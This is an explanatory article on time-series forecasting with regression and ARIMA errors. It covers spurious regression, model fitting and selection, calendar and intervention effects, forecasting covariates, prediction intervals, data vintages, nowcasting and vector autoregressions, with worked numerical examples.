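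Economists have nonetheless moved away from modelling the autocorrelation in recent decades. According to Baillie, Diebold and colleagues (2022), ordinary least squares is now the dominant approach. Analysts can correct its standard errors for autocorrelation afterwards, which is enough to test whether a coefficient is zero. The correction doesn't improve the forecasts, because it leaves the coefficients unchanged and the predictable part of the errors unmodelled.

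### Spurious regression

The problem is worse when the series are not stationary. OTexts' *Evaluating the regression model* regresses the number of air passengers in Australia on rice production in Guinea. The $R^2$, the share of the target's variation that the regression accounts for, is 0.958, and the t-statistic on rice is 30. The two series are unrelated except that both rose over the same decades.

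This can happen even without a steady trend. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) generated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each 50 observations long, and regressed one walk in each pair on the other. The average size of the t-statistic was 4.5, when it should have been about 0.8, and a conventional test found a significant relationship in about three-quarters of the pairs. They estimated that a 5% test would need a cut-off of 11.2 instead of about 2.

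They then tried one to five unrelated covariates at a time, and repeated each regression on the changes in the series.

| Unrelated covariates | False positives, levels | Average adjusted $R^2$, levels | False positives, changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 0.26 | 8% |
| 2 | 78% | 0.34 | 4% |
| 3 | 93% | 0.46 | 2% |
| 4 | 95% | 0.55 | 10% |
| 5 | 96% | 0.59 | 6% |

With only 100 simulations in each row, the last column is roughly what a sound 5% test would produce. The test fails in levels because it assumes errors with no autocorrelation. If the covariates have no effect, the error $n_t$ is the target apart from a constant, and the target is a random walk.

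A longer series makes the problem worse. Giles (2015) describes a 1986 proof by Peter Phillips that the t-statistics in a spurious regression grow without limit as the sample grows. In McCallum's simulations, the rate of false positives rose from 67% with 50 observations to 93% with 1,000.

The residuals usually contain a warning sign. The Durbin-Watson statistic is close to 2 when neighbouring residuals are uncorrelated and close to 0 when they are almost the same. For a single covariate in levels, Granger and Newbold found an average of 0.32. McCallum argues that no competent analyst would stop at such a result. When he fitted the random-walk regressions with AR(1) errors, false positives fell from 67% to 9% with 50 observations and from 77% to 7% with 100.

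But an AR(1) error is not always enough. McCallum also simulated ARIMA(0,1,1) series, whose changes follow a moving average. With an AR(1) error, the false-positive rate was 17% with 50 observations and still 13% with 1,000. When he added a moving average term, the rate was 14% with 50 observations, 8% with 100 and 5% with 1,000. McCallum concludes that the spurious regression problem is "itself arguably spurious" for careful analysts. His results seem to be a better reason to choose the error model carefully than to stop worrying about the problem, especially with short series.

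The simpler remedies also fail for some series. Vera-Valdés and Martínez Olmos find that adding last period's value of the target to the regression reduces false positives for random walks without drift, but not for series with structural breaks, nonlinearities or long memory (autocorrelation that dies away very slowly). This matters for labour-market data, which had a sharp structural break in 2020.

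### The steps of a fit

The analyst first plots the series and decides whether to take logarithms. If both series are in logarithms, $\beta$ is approximately the percentage change in the target for a 1% change in the covariate.

Next comes differencing. If $n_t$ needs a first difference, subtracting last month's equation from this month's gives

$$(1-B)y_t = \beta(1-B)x_t + (1-B)n_t.$$

After differencing, the same $\beta$ links changes in the indicators to changes in the series being forecast, and the differenced errors follow an ARMA model. Differencing cancels the constant, so the data cannot identify an intercept when the errors need differencing, as MathWorks' *Regression Models with Time Series Errors* notes. A constant added to the differenced equation is a drift, a fixed amount of growth per month.

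Differencing has to apply to both the target and the covariates. Suppose $\beta=2$ and $x$ rises permanently by one unit. In the equation above, $y$ rises by 2 and stays there. If the analyst differences only the target, the equation becomes $(1-B)y_t = 2x_t + \dots$, and the same rise in $x$ adds 2 to $y$ every month from then on. The usual advice is to difference all the variables even when only some are non-stationary. The exception is cointegration, where non-stationary series share a long-run relationship that makes a regression in levels valid.

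Most software differences the data automatically when the user specifies ARIMA errors. *Research tips* reported in 2010 that R's `arima()` had a bug that made it estimate the coefficients from undifferenced data. Anyone using unfamiliar software can difference the series by hand, fit a regression with ARMA errors and check whether the coefficient is close to the software's estimate.

The analyst next chooses the order of the error model. Because $n_t$ cannot be calculated without an estimate of $\beta$, the analyst either examines the residuals from a provisional regression or lets the software try many orders and keep the one with the lowest AICc.

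For estimation, the AR(1) case shows what the software does. With a constant included and the lagged target moved to the left, the single-equation form used earlier to explain the common-factor restriction is

$$y_t - \phi y_{t-1} = \beta_0(1-\phi) + \beta(x_t - \phi x_{t-1}) + \varepsilon_t.$$

For any trial value of $\phi$, this is an ordinary regression with uncorrelated errors. The software tries different values of $\phi$ until it finds the best fit. When $\phi$ is close to 1, the model is nearly a regression in first differences, which explains why an AR(1) error worked so well on McCallum's random walks.

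With moving average terms there is no such shortcut, and most programs use maximum likelihood, choosing the coefficients that make the observed data most probable if the innovations are normal. According to *Estimation*, the results are very similar to those from minimising the squared innovations. The seasonal-adjustment program X-13ARIMA-SEATS finds the maximum by iterative generalized least squares, as the U.S. Census Bureau explains in the program's manual. In outline, the method alternates between estimating the regression coefficients for a given error model and re-estimating the error model for given regression coefficients.

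Candidate models then compete on AICc, where lower is better:

$$\text{AICc} = -2\log L + 2k + \frac{2k(k+1)}{T-k-1}.$$

Here $L$ is the maximised likelihood, $k$ is the number of estimated parameters (including the variance of the innovations) and $T$ is the number of observations. The last two terms penalise extra parameters, more heavily when the series is short. The likelihood depends on the data being fitted, so AICc values are comparable only between models fitted to the same observations with the same differencing and transformation.

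Finally, the analyst checks the innovations. A fitted model has two sets of residuals, and software may report either. The regression residuals are estimates of $n_t$, which the model expects to be autocorrelated. Only the estimates of $\varepsilon_t$ should look like white noise. The Ljung-Box test combines their first $h$ autocorrelations, $r_1$ to $r_h$, into one number:

$$Q = T(T+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{r_k^2}{T-k}.$$

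A large $Q$, with a p-value below 0.05, means that the innovations still contain a pattern.

### Consumption and income in the United States

The textbook's main example uses quarterly percentage changes in US consumer spending and disposable income from 1970 to 2010. Percentage changes are already stationary, so the series need no differencing. In *Regression with ARIMA errors in R*, also from the earlier edition, an automatic search chooses ARIMA(1,0,2) errors:

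$$y_t = 0.60 + 0.20\,x_t + n_t,$$
$$n_t = 0.69\,n_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t - 0.58\,\varepsilon_{t-1} + 0.20\,\varepsilon_{t-2}.$$

If income grows one percentage point faster in a quarter, spending grows about 0.20 points faster in the same quarter. The standard error is 0.046, which gives a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.29. The innovations have a standard deviation of 0.57 points, so a one-point change in income growth changes next quarter's forecast by less than the size of a typical innovation.

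Suppose spending grew by 1.1% last quarter and income by 1.0%. The regression residual is $1.1 - 0.60 - 0.20 = 0.30$. Suppose also that the last two innovations were 0.2 and, before that, −0.1. The forecast of the next $n_t$ is

$$0.69\times0.30 - 0.58\times0.2 + 0.20\times(-0.1) = 0.07.$$

If income grows by 0.7% next quarter, the forecast for spending growth is $0.60 + 0.14 + 0.07 = 0.81$%. The error model contributes only 0.07 percentage points because the autocorrelation in $n_t$ is weak.

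The innovations pass the Ljung-Box test, with a p-value of 0.1 using eight autocorrelations and 0.50 in *Dynamic regression models*, which uses twelve. This difference is a good reason to choose the number of autocorrelations before looking at the result.

*Dynamic regression models* reports almost the same income coefficient, 0.198, for a later version of the data. Ordinary least squares on that version gives 0.27. Both methods would estimate the same quantity if the equation were right, so a gap this large may be partly chance and partly a sign that the equation is missing something. It may be missing a delayed response, because it includes only current income and, as the textbook notes, people may take several months to adjust their spending after losing a job.

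*Dynamic regression models* also fits daily electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria during 2014, with temperature, squared temperature and a weekday indicator as covariates. The coefficients are sensible, since estimated demand is lowest at about 21°C and rises on colder and hotter days. But the model fails the Ljung-Box test, with a p-value of about one in a million, so its residuals appear to be autocorrelated. The forecasts may still be useful, although the prediction intervals assume uncorrelated residuals. The usual response is to look for a missing covariate, a missing lag or a better seasonal term.

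### Choosing the lags

The analyst can use AICc to decide how many lags of the covariate to keep in the model. OTexts illustrates this with the US insurance company's monthly quotation requests and television advertising for the 40 months from January 2002 to April 2005.

A model with three lags cannot use the first three months because the advertising data start in January 2002. OTexts therefore fits all four candidates to the remaining 37 months.

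| Advertising included | AICc |
|---|---|
| Current month only | 68.5 |
| Current month and one lag | 60.0 |
| Current month and two lags | 62.8 |
| Current month and three lags | 65.5 |

The model with one lag has the lowest AICc. Its AICc is 8.5 lower than the current-month model's, which is strong evidence that advertising has some delayed effect. It is only 2.8 lower than the two-lag model's, so the case against a second lag is weaker. *Dynamic regression models* repeats the exercise with newer software. There, the three-lag model has the smallest innovation variance (0.206 against 0.209 for one lag) but a clearly worse AICc, because the closer fit does not justify the extra coefficients.

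OTexts then refits the winner to all the available data:

$$y_t = 2.04 + 1.26\,x_t + 0.16\,x_{t-1} + n_t,$$

with AR(3) errors. A permanent one-unit rise in advertising adds 1.26 to quotations in the first month and 1.42 from the second month on, so nearly nine-tenths of the effect comes at once. If the company keeps advertising at 8 units, the forecasts settle at about $2.04 + 1.42\times8 = 13.4$.

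The refitted model's AICc is 65.4. This is 5.4 higher than before, even though the equation has the same form, because the likelihood now covers more months. An analyst who fitted each candidate to as many months as possible would have compared 65.4 with the three-lag model's 65.5 and concluded that the two models were about equally good.

The same procedure can select covariates as well as lags, by fitting every subset and keeping the one with the lowest AICc. This becomes risky with many candidates. Ten covariates have 1,024 subsets, and some will score well by luck. Three indicators, each with its current value and twelve lags, would add 39 coefficients to the model, which is a lot for ten years of monthly data. Free Range Stats' *Simulations to explore excessive lagged X variables in time series modelling* (2017) calls this a trap for short series and warns that stepwise selection, which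 adds or drops one variable at a time, does not avoid it. The post suggests the lasso, which shrinks weak coefficients to zero, might do better. For a series such as job openings, picking a few lags on economic grounds and testing only those is probably safer.

### Treating seasonal patterns alike

Seasonality can mislead a regression much as a trend can. *Time Series Regression with Trends* points out that two series can appear related only because they share a seasonal pattern. For example, job openings and garden furniture sales might both rise every spring, and a regression on the raw figures would give furniture sales a large coefficient.

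A mismatch causes a different problem. Suppose a seasonally adjusted target responds to the non-seasonal part of a covariate with coefficient $\beta$, but the analyst uses the covariate's unadjusted figures. If $V$ is the variance of the non-seasonal part and $W$ is the variance of the seasonal part, ordinary least squares will estimate

$$\beta\,\frac{V}{V+W}$$

on average in a long sample. With seasonal swings that have three times the variance of the rest, the estimate is a quarter of the true effect. The forecasts also inherit a seasonal pattern that the adjusted target does not have. The reverse mismatch, an unadjusted target with an adjusted covariate, is usually less harmful because seasonal error terms can pick up the target's own pattern.

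The simplest policy is to use either adjusted figures for all the series or unadjusted figures for all of them. With unadjusted monthly figures, the regression with SARIMA errors becomes

$$(1-B)^d(1-B^{12})^D y_t = \beta\,(1-B)^d(1-B^{12})^D x_t + w_t,$$

where $w_t$ follows a stationary ARMA model. Both series lose any fixed seasonal pattern, and $\beta$ then measures whether an unusual change in $x$ for the time of year goes with an unusual change in $y$. Indicator variables for the calendar months cannot be in such a model, because seasonal differencing turns them into zeros.

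### Calendar effects, outliers and interventions in official statistics

Statistical agencies routinely use regression with ARIMA errors, under the name regARIMA, in seasonal adjustment. In July 2012, the U.S. Census Bureau released X-13ARIMA-SEATS, which combines the bureau's earlier X-12-ARIMA program with a seasonal-adjustment module from the Bank of Spain. Its automatic model selection is largely based on TRAMO, by Victor Gómez and Agustín Maravall. The regARIMA step estimates calendar effects and outliers so that the program can separate them from the seasonal pattern. It also extends the series with forecasts.

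Trading-day variables describe which days of the week occur five times in a month. The simplest version is the number of weekdays minus 2.5 times the number of Saturdays and Sundays. It is −4 for March 2025, which had 21 weekdays and 10 weekend days, and 3 for March 2027, which will have 23 and 8. If the coefficient were 0.2% per unit, the calendar alone would make a monthly sales series about 1.4% higher in March 2027 than in March 2025. This version suits monthly totals. For end-of-month counts, the program uses the day of the week on which the month ends.

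Easter needs its own variable because it moves between March and April. The program takes a chosen number of days before Easter and calculates the share that falls in each month. With a window of eight days, Easter on 31 March 2024 gives 1 for March and 0 for April, and Easter on 5 April 2026 gives 0.5 for each. The program then subtracts each month's average share over 500 years of the Gregorian calendar, so the variable measures only departures from the usual pattern. It can use AICc to decide whether a series needs the trading-day or Easter variables.

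Outlier variables handle events that ARIMA errors would describe badly. An additive outlier affects a single month, and a level shift moves the series permanently. The program can search for both. Without these variables, one extreme month could distort every coefficient estimate. They do not help predict the next shock, because nobody knows its date.

Representing a dated event by a regressor with dependent errors goes back to George Box and George Tiao's *Intervention Analysis with Applications to Economic and Environmental Problems* (1975). They applied the method to smog in Los Angeles and to US consumer prices, and used a difference equation, as in a transfer function, to let an event's effect build up or fade.

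SAS refits a version of the smog model to monthly ozone readings from 1955 to 1972. One variable is a step, equal to 0 before 1960 and 1 from 1960 on. SAS seasonally differences both ozone and the step, so the coefficient is a lasting change in level. The estimate is −1.33, with a standard error of 0.19. Ozone readings in 1955 and 1956 ranged from 2.0 to 8.7.

The same model has two more variables, for the summers and winters from 1966, which SAS leaves undifferenced so that their effects accumulate. The summer coefficient of −0.24 means that summer ozone fell by a further 0.24 each year, or about 1.7 in total by 1972. A gradual fall is plausible because the rules applied to the engines of new cars, and drivers replaced their old cars gradually. The winter coefficient, −0.08, is not statistically significant.

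SAS then forecasts ozone for 12 months beyond the data. The model does not forecast its own inputs, so the user has to supply the future values of all three variables, which is easy for variables that depend only on the date.

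## Where do the covariate's future values come from?

Unlike the ozone variables, an indicator such as the unemployment rate has future values that nobody knows. In the regression

$$y_t = \beta x_t + n_t,$$

this month's covariate helps to account for this month's target, so forecasting next month's target takes next month's covariate. If the data end in May and the model links job openings to unemployment in the same month, a forecast of June openings needs June unemployment, and a forecast of December openings needs December unemployment. Francis Diebold, in his textbook *Elements of Forecasting*, calls this the "forecasting the right-hand-side variables problem".

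### Known, lagged, forecast and assumed values

Calendar effects and time trends are known-future covariates. *Forecasting with regression*, from an earlier edition of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook, forecasts Australia's quarterly beer production from a trend and seasonal indicators alone, so every input is known in advance. Such covariates take almost no effort to use, but few economic indicators are of this kind. A firm's own plans are almost as reliable. The insurance company in the earlier example sets its advertising budget, so it can enter next year's figures, and the forecast will be sound as long as the company keeps to its plan.

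A past-only covariate can enter with a lag instead. To forecast $h$ months ahead, the analyst fits

$$y_{t+h} = \beta_0 + \beta_h x_t + u_{t+h}$$

and repeats this for each horizon. The three-month forecast comes from a regression of the target on the covariate three months earlier, and the six-month forecast comes from another regression with a six-month lag. Every input is then an observed number. Diebold notes that all the variables on the right must have lags of at least $h$ periods, or the original problem returns.

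This gives the usual forecast of what to expect given today's data, but it has several drawbacks. Twelve horizons need twelve sets of coefficients, and each regression loses $h$ months of data. The errors also overlap, because the three-month errors for June and July both contain the surprises of May and June, so the usual standard errors are unreliable. Finally, the regression cannot use anything that happens to $x$ between now and the target month, though this does not matter if the covariate takes $h$ months or more to act.

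The analyst can also forecast $x$ separately, with an ARIMA model or by taking a figure from a government agency, and insert the result into the same-month equation. This answers the same question with only one equation for the target, and it lets in outside expertise. However, any error in the forecast of $x$ passes into the forecast of $y$, multiplied by $\beta$. *Forecasting with regression* warns that predicting the covariates is often harder than predicting the target without them. (A vector autoregression forecasts both series jointly.)

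The lagged regression and the separate forecast of $x$ sometimes give the same forecast of $y$. Let $\beta=2$ and let $x$ follow an AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.8. The best three-month forecast of $x$ is $0.8^3x_t$, which makes the forecast of $y$ equal to $1.02x_t$. A regression of $y_{t+3}$ on $x_t$ would give the same coefficient of 1.02 in a long sample. The two forecasts differ when the AR(1) model for $x$ is wrong. The lagged regression still estimates the best coefficient on $x_t$, though the estimate may be noisy in a short sample. Diebold prefers a single regression on lagged covariates to fitting a separate univariate model for $x$.

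Forecasts based on assumed values show what $y$ would be if $x$ followed a given path. In the insurance equation, holding advertising at 6, 8 or 10 units gives long-run quotations of 10.6, 13.4 or 16.2. This is useful to a company choosing its budget. It is less useful for predicting what will happen, since, as OTexts' *Scenario forecasting* points out, each scenario may have a low probability. Scenarios about policy need more care. Diebold stresses that regressions are models of correlation, so if a government brought unemployment down by half a point, openings would not necessarily change by half the coefficient.

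### How accurate must a forecast of the covariate be?

A forecaster who has no good value for future $x$ can always use its mean, which amounts to leaving the covariate out. A forecast of $x$ is therefore useful only if it improves on the mean.

Measure $x$ and $y$ from their means. Let $\hat{x}$ be the forecast of $x$, with mean squared error $m$, and let $n$ be unpredictable noise with variance $\sigma_n^2$. The error in the forecast of $y$ is $\beta(x-\hat{x}) + n$. If the error in $\hat{x}$ is uncorrelated with $n$, the mean squared error for $y$ is

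$$\beta^2 m + \sigma_n^2.$$

Inserting the mean of $x$ gives $\beta^2\,\text{Var}(x) + \sigma_n^2$. The forecast of $x$ therefore helps only if

$$m < \text{Var}(x).$$

With $\beta=2$ and both variances equal to 1, the numbers are as follows.

| Value used for future $x$ | Mean squared error for $x$ | Mean squared error for $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Actual value | 0 | 1.0 |
| Fairly good forecast | 0.5 | 3.0 |
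| Mean of $x$ | 1 | 5.0 |
| Poor forecast | 1.2 | 5.8 |

The rule does not depend on the coefficient $\beta$. A stronger relationship increases both the gain from a good forecast of $x$ and the loss from a bad one, so it does not make a bad forecast worth using. In the last row, the forecast is worse than one that leaves out $x$, even though the equation is correct and its coefficient is exact.

The rule applies to forecasts used without adjustment. A poor forecast may still contain some information, which the analyst can use by shrinking the forecast towards the mean. Suppose the poor forecast has a variance of 1.6 and a covariance of 0.7 with the actual $x$. Its mean squared error is $1 + 1.6 - 2\times0.7 = 1.2$. Multiplying the forecast by $0.7/1.6 = 0.44$ lowers this to 0.69, and the error for $y$ falls from 5.8 to 3.8. The forecast failed the test because it varied too much, which the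 analyst could have found by regressing past outcomes on past forecasts.

Richard Ashley proposed a criterion of this kind in 1983, now called Ashley's index, for judging whether forecasts of macroeconomic variables are good enough to use as inputs to other forecasts. However, the analyst has to estimate both sides of the inequality. If $m$ is 0.8 times the variance over a few dozen past forecasts, the apparent improvement over the mean may well be due to chance. In *Testing for the usefulness of forecasts*, Lin, Chou and Chou (2011) therefore turn the index into formal tests, one based on a ratio and one on a difference, and add a Bayesian version. They apply these to forecasts of six macroeconomic series from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running US survey.

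Evidence suggests that economic forecasts often beat naive ones by only a small margin. D'Agostino, Giannone and Surico, in *(Un)Predictability and Macroeconomic Stability*, studied 131 monthly US series, three statistical methods, the Federal Reserve's internal forecasts and the same professional survey. They found that the advantage over naive forecasts had shrunk sharply since the mid-1980s for several measures of inflation and real activity. The economy had become steadier, which left less variation to predict. *Assessing the forecasters* (1999) found that the inflation and growth forecasts of the UK Treasury, the London Business School and the National Institute were of little use more than 18 months ahead.

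### A harder rival than the mean

The break-even rule compares the covariate model with a constant forecast. In practice, the alternative is usually a univariate ARIMA forecast, which already uses the target's persistence.

If $\beta$ is still 2 and the variances are still 1, but both $x$ and $n$ follow AR(1) processes with a coefficient of 0.8, then $y$ is also an AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.8, and its variance is 5. An ARIMA forecast from $y$'s own history has a one-month mean squared error of $5\times(1-0.8^2) = 1.8$. The covariate model can also predict part of $n$, so its error is $4m + 0.36$. A forecast of $x$ with $m=0.5$ is well within the break-even rule, but it now gives an error of 2.36, which is worse than the ARIMA model's. The covariate model wins only if $m$ is below 0.36, which is exactly the error of an AR(1) forecast of $x$. An analyst who forecasts $x$ from its own past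 will therefore only match the univariate forecast of $y$, and needs other information about future $x$ to beat it.

The covariate helps more when it is more persistent than the noise. In the next table, $x$ is the same as before, but $n$ is white noise. The covariate model uses an AR(1) forecast of $x$, and the univariate model is the best ARMA model for $y$.

| Months ahead | Mean squared error, univariate | Mean squared error, with covariate | Reduction |
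|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.86 | 2.44 | 15% |
| 3 | 4.12 | 3.95 | 4% |
| 6 | 4.77 | 4.73 | 1% |
| 12 | 4.98 | 4.98 | 0% |

Past values of $x$ help here because they show how much of the latest movement in $y$ was temporary noise. This gain mostly disappears within half a year, although the same-month coefficient is 2 at every horizon.

These calculations assume that the analyst knows the coefficients. Estimating them adds error, and the covariate model has more coefficients to estimate. Clark and McCracken (2006), in *Combining Forecasts From Nested Models*, note that covariates often have little true predictive content, in which case the extra error can outweigh the gain from including them.

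Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2021), in *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, used simulations to compare models with covariates against a simple autoregression for the target. In one of the more favourable cases without structural breaks, knowing the covariates' future values cut the mean squared error by 21% relative to the autoregression. Forecasting each covariate with an AR(1) cut it by only 7%, so two-thirds of the benefit disappeared even without breaks. Setting the covariates to their averages made the error 17% higher than the autoregression's.

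### Why the prediction intervals are too narrow

Software for regression with ARIMA errors normally treats the future covariates as exact. In MathWorks' formula, for example, the covariate term is the same in the outcome and the forecast, so it cancels and the forecast variance comes entirely from the ARIMA errors. In the notation above, the software reports $\sigma_n^2$ when the true figure is $\beta^2 m + \sigma_n^2$.

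With $\beta=2$, $\sigma_n^2=1$ and $m=0.5$, the reported 95% interval is the forecast plus or minus 1.96. The true standard deviation of the forecast error is $\sqrt{3}=1.73$, so the interval should be plus or minus 3.39. The reported interval would contain the outcome about 74% of the time. Tashman (2018) calls such intervals "erroneously narrow" in *Beware of Standard Prediction Intervals for Causal Models* and uses a case study to show how serious the problem can be.

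*Forecasting* (the same edition as the beer example) predicts US consumption for eight quarters by assuming that income will grow at its historical average rate. The intervals are narrower than those of a model without income, which the textbook attributes to income explaining some of the variation. The comparison is not quite fair, because the intervals are conditional on the assumed income growth, as the textbook says, and leave out the uncertainty about it. Including that uncertainty should widen the one-quarter interval by only about 6%, given a coefficient of 0.20, an innovation standard deviation of 0.57 points and, say, a standard deviation of 1 point for income growth.

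The uncertainty added by forecasting the covariate can be much larger in other models, and it can vary with the covariate's value. The electricity model for Victoria contains the terms $-7.947\,T + 0.1865\,T^2$, where $T$ is the day's maximum temperature, and its one-day forecasts have a standard deviation of 7.0 gigawatts when $T$ is given. Suppose the temperature forecast has a standard error of 3°C. If the forecast is 26°C, the true standard deviation for demand is 9.1 gigawatts. At 35°C, it is 17.0 because demand rises steeply with each extra degree. The software's interval, which is based on 7.0, would then be less than half as wide as it should be on the days when a power company most needs it.

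Simulation can produce forecast intervals for $y$ that include the uncertainty in $x$. The analyst fits a model to $x$ and uses it to generate a random future path, drawing innovations from the fitted distribution or from past residuals. The analyst then generates a random path for the regression error $n$ from its ARIMA model and puts both paths into the regression to get one possible future for $y$. After 10,000 repetitions, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of $y$ for each month form a 95% interval. If the forecasts of $x$ come from an agency, the random paths should deviate from them by amounts typical of the agency's past errors at each horizon. If surprises in $x$ and $n$ tend to occur together, the analyst should draw them in pairs from the same month.

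In the electricity case, simulation also corrects the central forecast. The average of $T^2$ exceeds the square of the average temperature by the temperature's variance, which is 9, so expected demand is $0.1865\times9 = 1.7$ gigawatts higher than if we simply insert the temperature forecast.

Economists worked out formulas for the problem long ago. Feldstein (1971), in *The Error of Forecast in Econometric Models*, gave the standard error for a single equation with random future covariates, and the equivalent for a system of equations. A full calculation also has to allow for error in the estimated coefficients, which matters more when the covariate is far from its usual range. For a simple regression with $T$ observations, the textbook's interval is

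$$\hat{y} \pm 1.96\,\hat{\sigma}\,\sqrt{1 + 1/T + z^2/(T-1)},$$

where $z$ is the covariate's distance from its mean, in standard deviations. With 100 observations and $x$ at its mean, the square root is 1.005. With $x$ four standard deviations away, as many indicators were in 2020, it is 1.08. In a simulation, the analyst can allow for this by drawing a new set of coefficients for each path. No simulation allows for an event unlike anything in the data used to fit it.

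### Publication lags, revisions and vintages

Even the covariate's present value may be missing. Statistical agencies publish most headline indicators weeks or months after the period they describe, and their timetables differ. On 10 June, a forecaster might have the target up to April, the unemployment rate up to May and online postings up to last week. Forecasters usually call this the ragged edge, as does *Opening the Black Box* (2025), a paper on forecasting Singapore's GDP.

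Because of the publication lags, a June forecast made on that date has a horizon of one month for unemployment but two months for the target. A regression with a one-month lag of the target would need the target's May figure, which is not yet available.

Setting each lag by what is available on the forecast date is better than cutting every series back to April, which would tidy the data but discard the newest information. The equation for June then uses April's target and May's unemployment rate, and is fitted to past data arranged the same way. Another option is to fill the gaps with forecasts. Dynamic factor models, which summarise many indicators by a few common movements, can do this systematically with a Kalman filter, a procedure that updates its estimates as data arrive. *Explainable Machine Learning for Macroeconomic and Financial Nowcasting* (2025) credits this combination with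 handling ragged edges, missing values and series of different frequencies. The Singapore study did not use the filter because its quarterly series were already complete and aligned.

Agencies also revise published figures, so the May figure that a forecaster downloads in June may differ from the May figure in next year's file. Each file is a vintage, the series as it stood on one date. A test that feeds today's vintage into a forecast dated 2015 uses revisions that had not been published in 2015.

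In the running example, testing on final data understates the forecast error. Suppose the first published value of $x$ is the final value plus random noise with a variance of 0.25. A test on final data gives a mean squared error of 1.0 for the same month's $y$, but the forecaster has to use the first published value, which raises the error to $4\times0.25+1 = 2.0$. Refitting the regression on first published values lowers the coefficient from 2 to 1.6 and the error to 1.8, still well above the test result. Revisions do less harm when the first figure is an efficient estimate and later changes reflect new information, because the coefficient of 2 then remains right for the first figure.

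Revisions to the target also affect the univariate benchmark, since an ARIMA model forecasts from the latest published values of $y$. In a fair comparison, both models use the same data vintage, and the forecaster decides beforehand whether to score them against the first published outcome or a revised one, because the ranking can depend on that choice.

### Nowcasting

Publication lags can also help. If an indicator for May comes out before the target for May, a same-month regression can estimate the target from the indicator's actual value. Economists call this nowcasting, which *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy* (2026) defines as estimating an indicator for the current or just-completed period before its official release. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, for instance, updates its estimate of GDP growth as new indicators come out.

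An indicator that has already been published has $m=0$ in the break-even rule, apart from revisions. In the second table's system above, where $x$ is persistent and $n$ is white noise, the best univariate estimate of the current month has a mean squared error of 3.63 if the latest published target is two months old. Using this month's $x$ reduces the error to 1.00. Adding $x$ improved none of the forecasts of future months in that table by nearly as much. For most economic indicators, a same-month regression may be most useful for estimating the current month before the target is published.

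A covariate can be useful before the month is over. *Nowcasting the euro area with social media data* (2025) used daily data from the discussion site Reddit to estimate two euro area series. It used only the data available 7, 14, 21 or 28 days before the end of the period and compared the results with an AR(1). The Reddit data were useful at every cut-off, and somewhat more useful when they covered more of the month. The paper used a mixed-data sampling (MIDAS) regression, which relates a monthly or quarterly target to more frequent data without first averaging them.

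A nowcast also gives later forecasts a better starting point, because the model can use the estimate for May in place of the missing value when it forecasts June. This advantage shrinks at longer horizons, at the same rate as the advantage from any other information about the present.

### Why ex post tests flatter covariate models

An ex post forecast uses the covariates' actual later values, whereas an ex ante forecast uses only what was available on the forecast date. Many comparisons of ARIMA with and without covariates are ex post, though they often aren't labeled that way. In a fixed-origin test, for example, the analyst often gives the software the covariates' actual values for the test period, so the forecast with covariates uses information from that period and the plain ARIMA forecast doesn't.

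*Forecasting with regression* recommends running both ex post and ex ante tests, because the difference between their errors shows whether the error comes from the model or from the covariate forecasts. In the running example, the ex post error is 1 and the ex ante error is 3, so two-thirds of the ex ante error comes from predicting $x$, and refining the equation for $y$ would reduce it little.

Using a covariate's actual future values exaggerates its usefulness most when something unusual happens. *Selecting a Model for Forecasting* works through a case with 50 observations, in which a covariate's mean jumps by four standard deviations in the month being forecast. For a covariate whose t-statistic would typically be about 4, leaving it out multiplied the mean squared error by 5.6 if the forecaster knew its value after the jump. Leaving it out multiplied the error by only 1.04 if the forecaster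 had to use the last observed value, and made no difference if the forecaster used the covariate's past mean. In those last two cases, the jump accounted for most of the error whether or not the equation included the covariate.

The larger simulations in *Selecting a Model for Forecasting* show the same gap. Averaged over five kinds of break, models with the relevant covariates had a mean squared error as low as 0.28 times that of an autoregression on the target alone when the covariates' future values were known. When the covariates were forecast with AR(1) models, the ratio was between 0.97 and 1.05. An ex post test over 2020 would likewise make almost any labour-market indicator look valuable.

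Once a break has appeared in the covariates, however, even crude forecasts of them can help a lot. In one set of simulations, the autoregression's mean squared error just after the break was 50.4. Adding covariates whose future values were forecast by an AR(1) reduced it to 18.3, and carrying forward their last observed values instead reduced it to 11.2.

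## What do vector autoregressions and other multivariate models offer?

A vector autoregression (VAR) forecasts the target and its covariates together, so the analyst does not need a separate forecast of $x$. It has one equation per series, and each equation contains the recent past of every series. With one covariate, one lag and no constants, the system is

$$y_t = \phi_{11}\,y_{t-1} + \phi_{12}\,x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_{y,t},$$
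$$x_t = \phi_{21}\,y_{t-1} + \phi_{22}\,x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_{x,t}.$$

The two innovations may be correlated within a month but not across months. Least squares can estimate each equation separately. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, credit vector autoregressions to the economist Christopher Sims and still consider them the natural starting point for small systems.

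The coefficient $\phi_{21}$ allows feedback from the target to the covariate. OTexts' *Vector autoregressions* gives an example from the 2008 financial crisis. The Australian government made cash payments to households in December, retailers reported strong sales, and the extra spending then raised incomes. A regression of spending on income cannot model that effect of spending on incomes. Job openings may likewise affect later unemployment.

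### Forecasting both series

Suppose the fitted equations, with both series measured from their means, are

$$y_t = 0.6\,y_{t-1} + 0.3\,x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_{y,t}, \qquad x_t = 0.1\,y_{t-1} + 0.8\,x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_{x,t},$$

and the latest values are $y=1$ and $x=2$. Setting the future innovations to zero gives the first month's forecasts:

$$\hat{y}_1 = 0.6\times1 + 0.3\times2 = 1.20, \qquad \hat{x}_1 = 0.1\times1 + 0.8\times2 = 1.70.$$

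The second month's forecasts use the first month's in place of data:

$$\hat{y}_2 = 0.6\times1.20 + 0.3\times1.70 = 1.23, \qquad \hat{x}_2 = 0.1\times1.20 + 0.8\times1.70 = 1.48.$$

The target is already above its mean, but its forecast keeps rising for two months because the covariate is higher still. The last column of the table shows the results with a feedback coefficient of 0 instead of 0.1.

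| Months ahead | Forecast of $x$ | Forecast of $y$ | Forecast of $y$ without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.70 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1.48 | 1.23 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.31 | 1.18 | 1.10 |
| 6 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| 12 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.20 |

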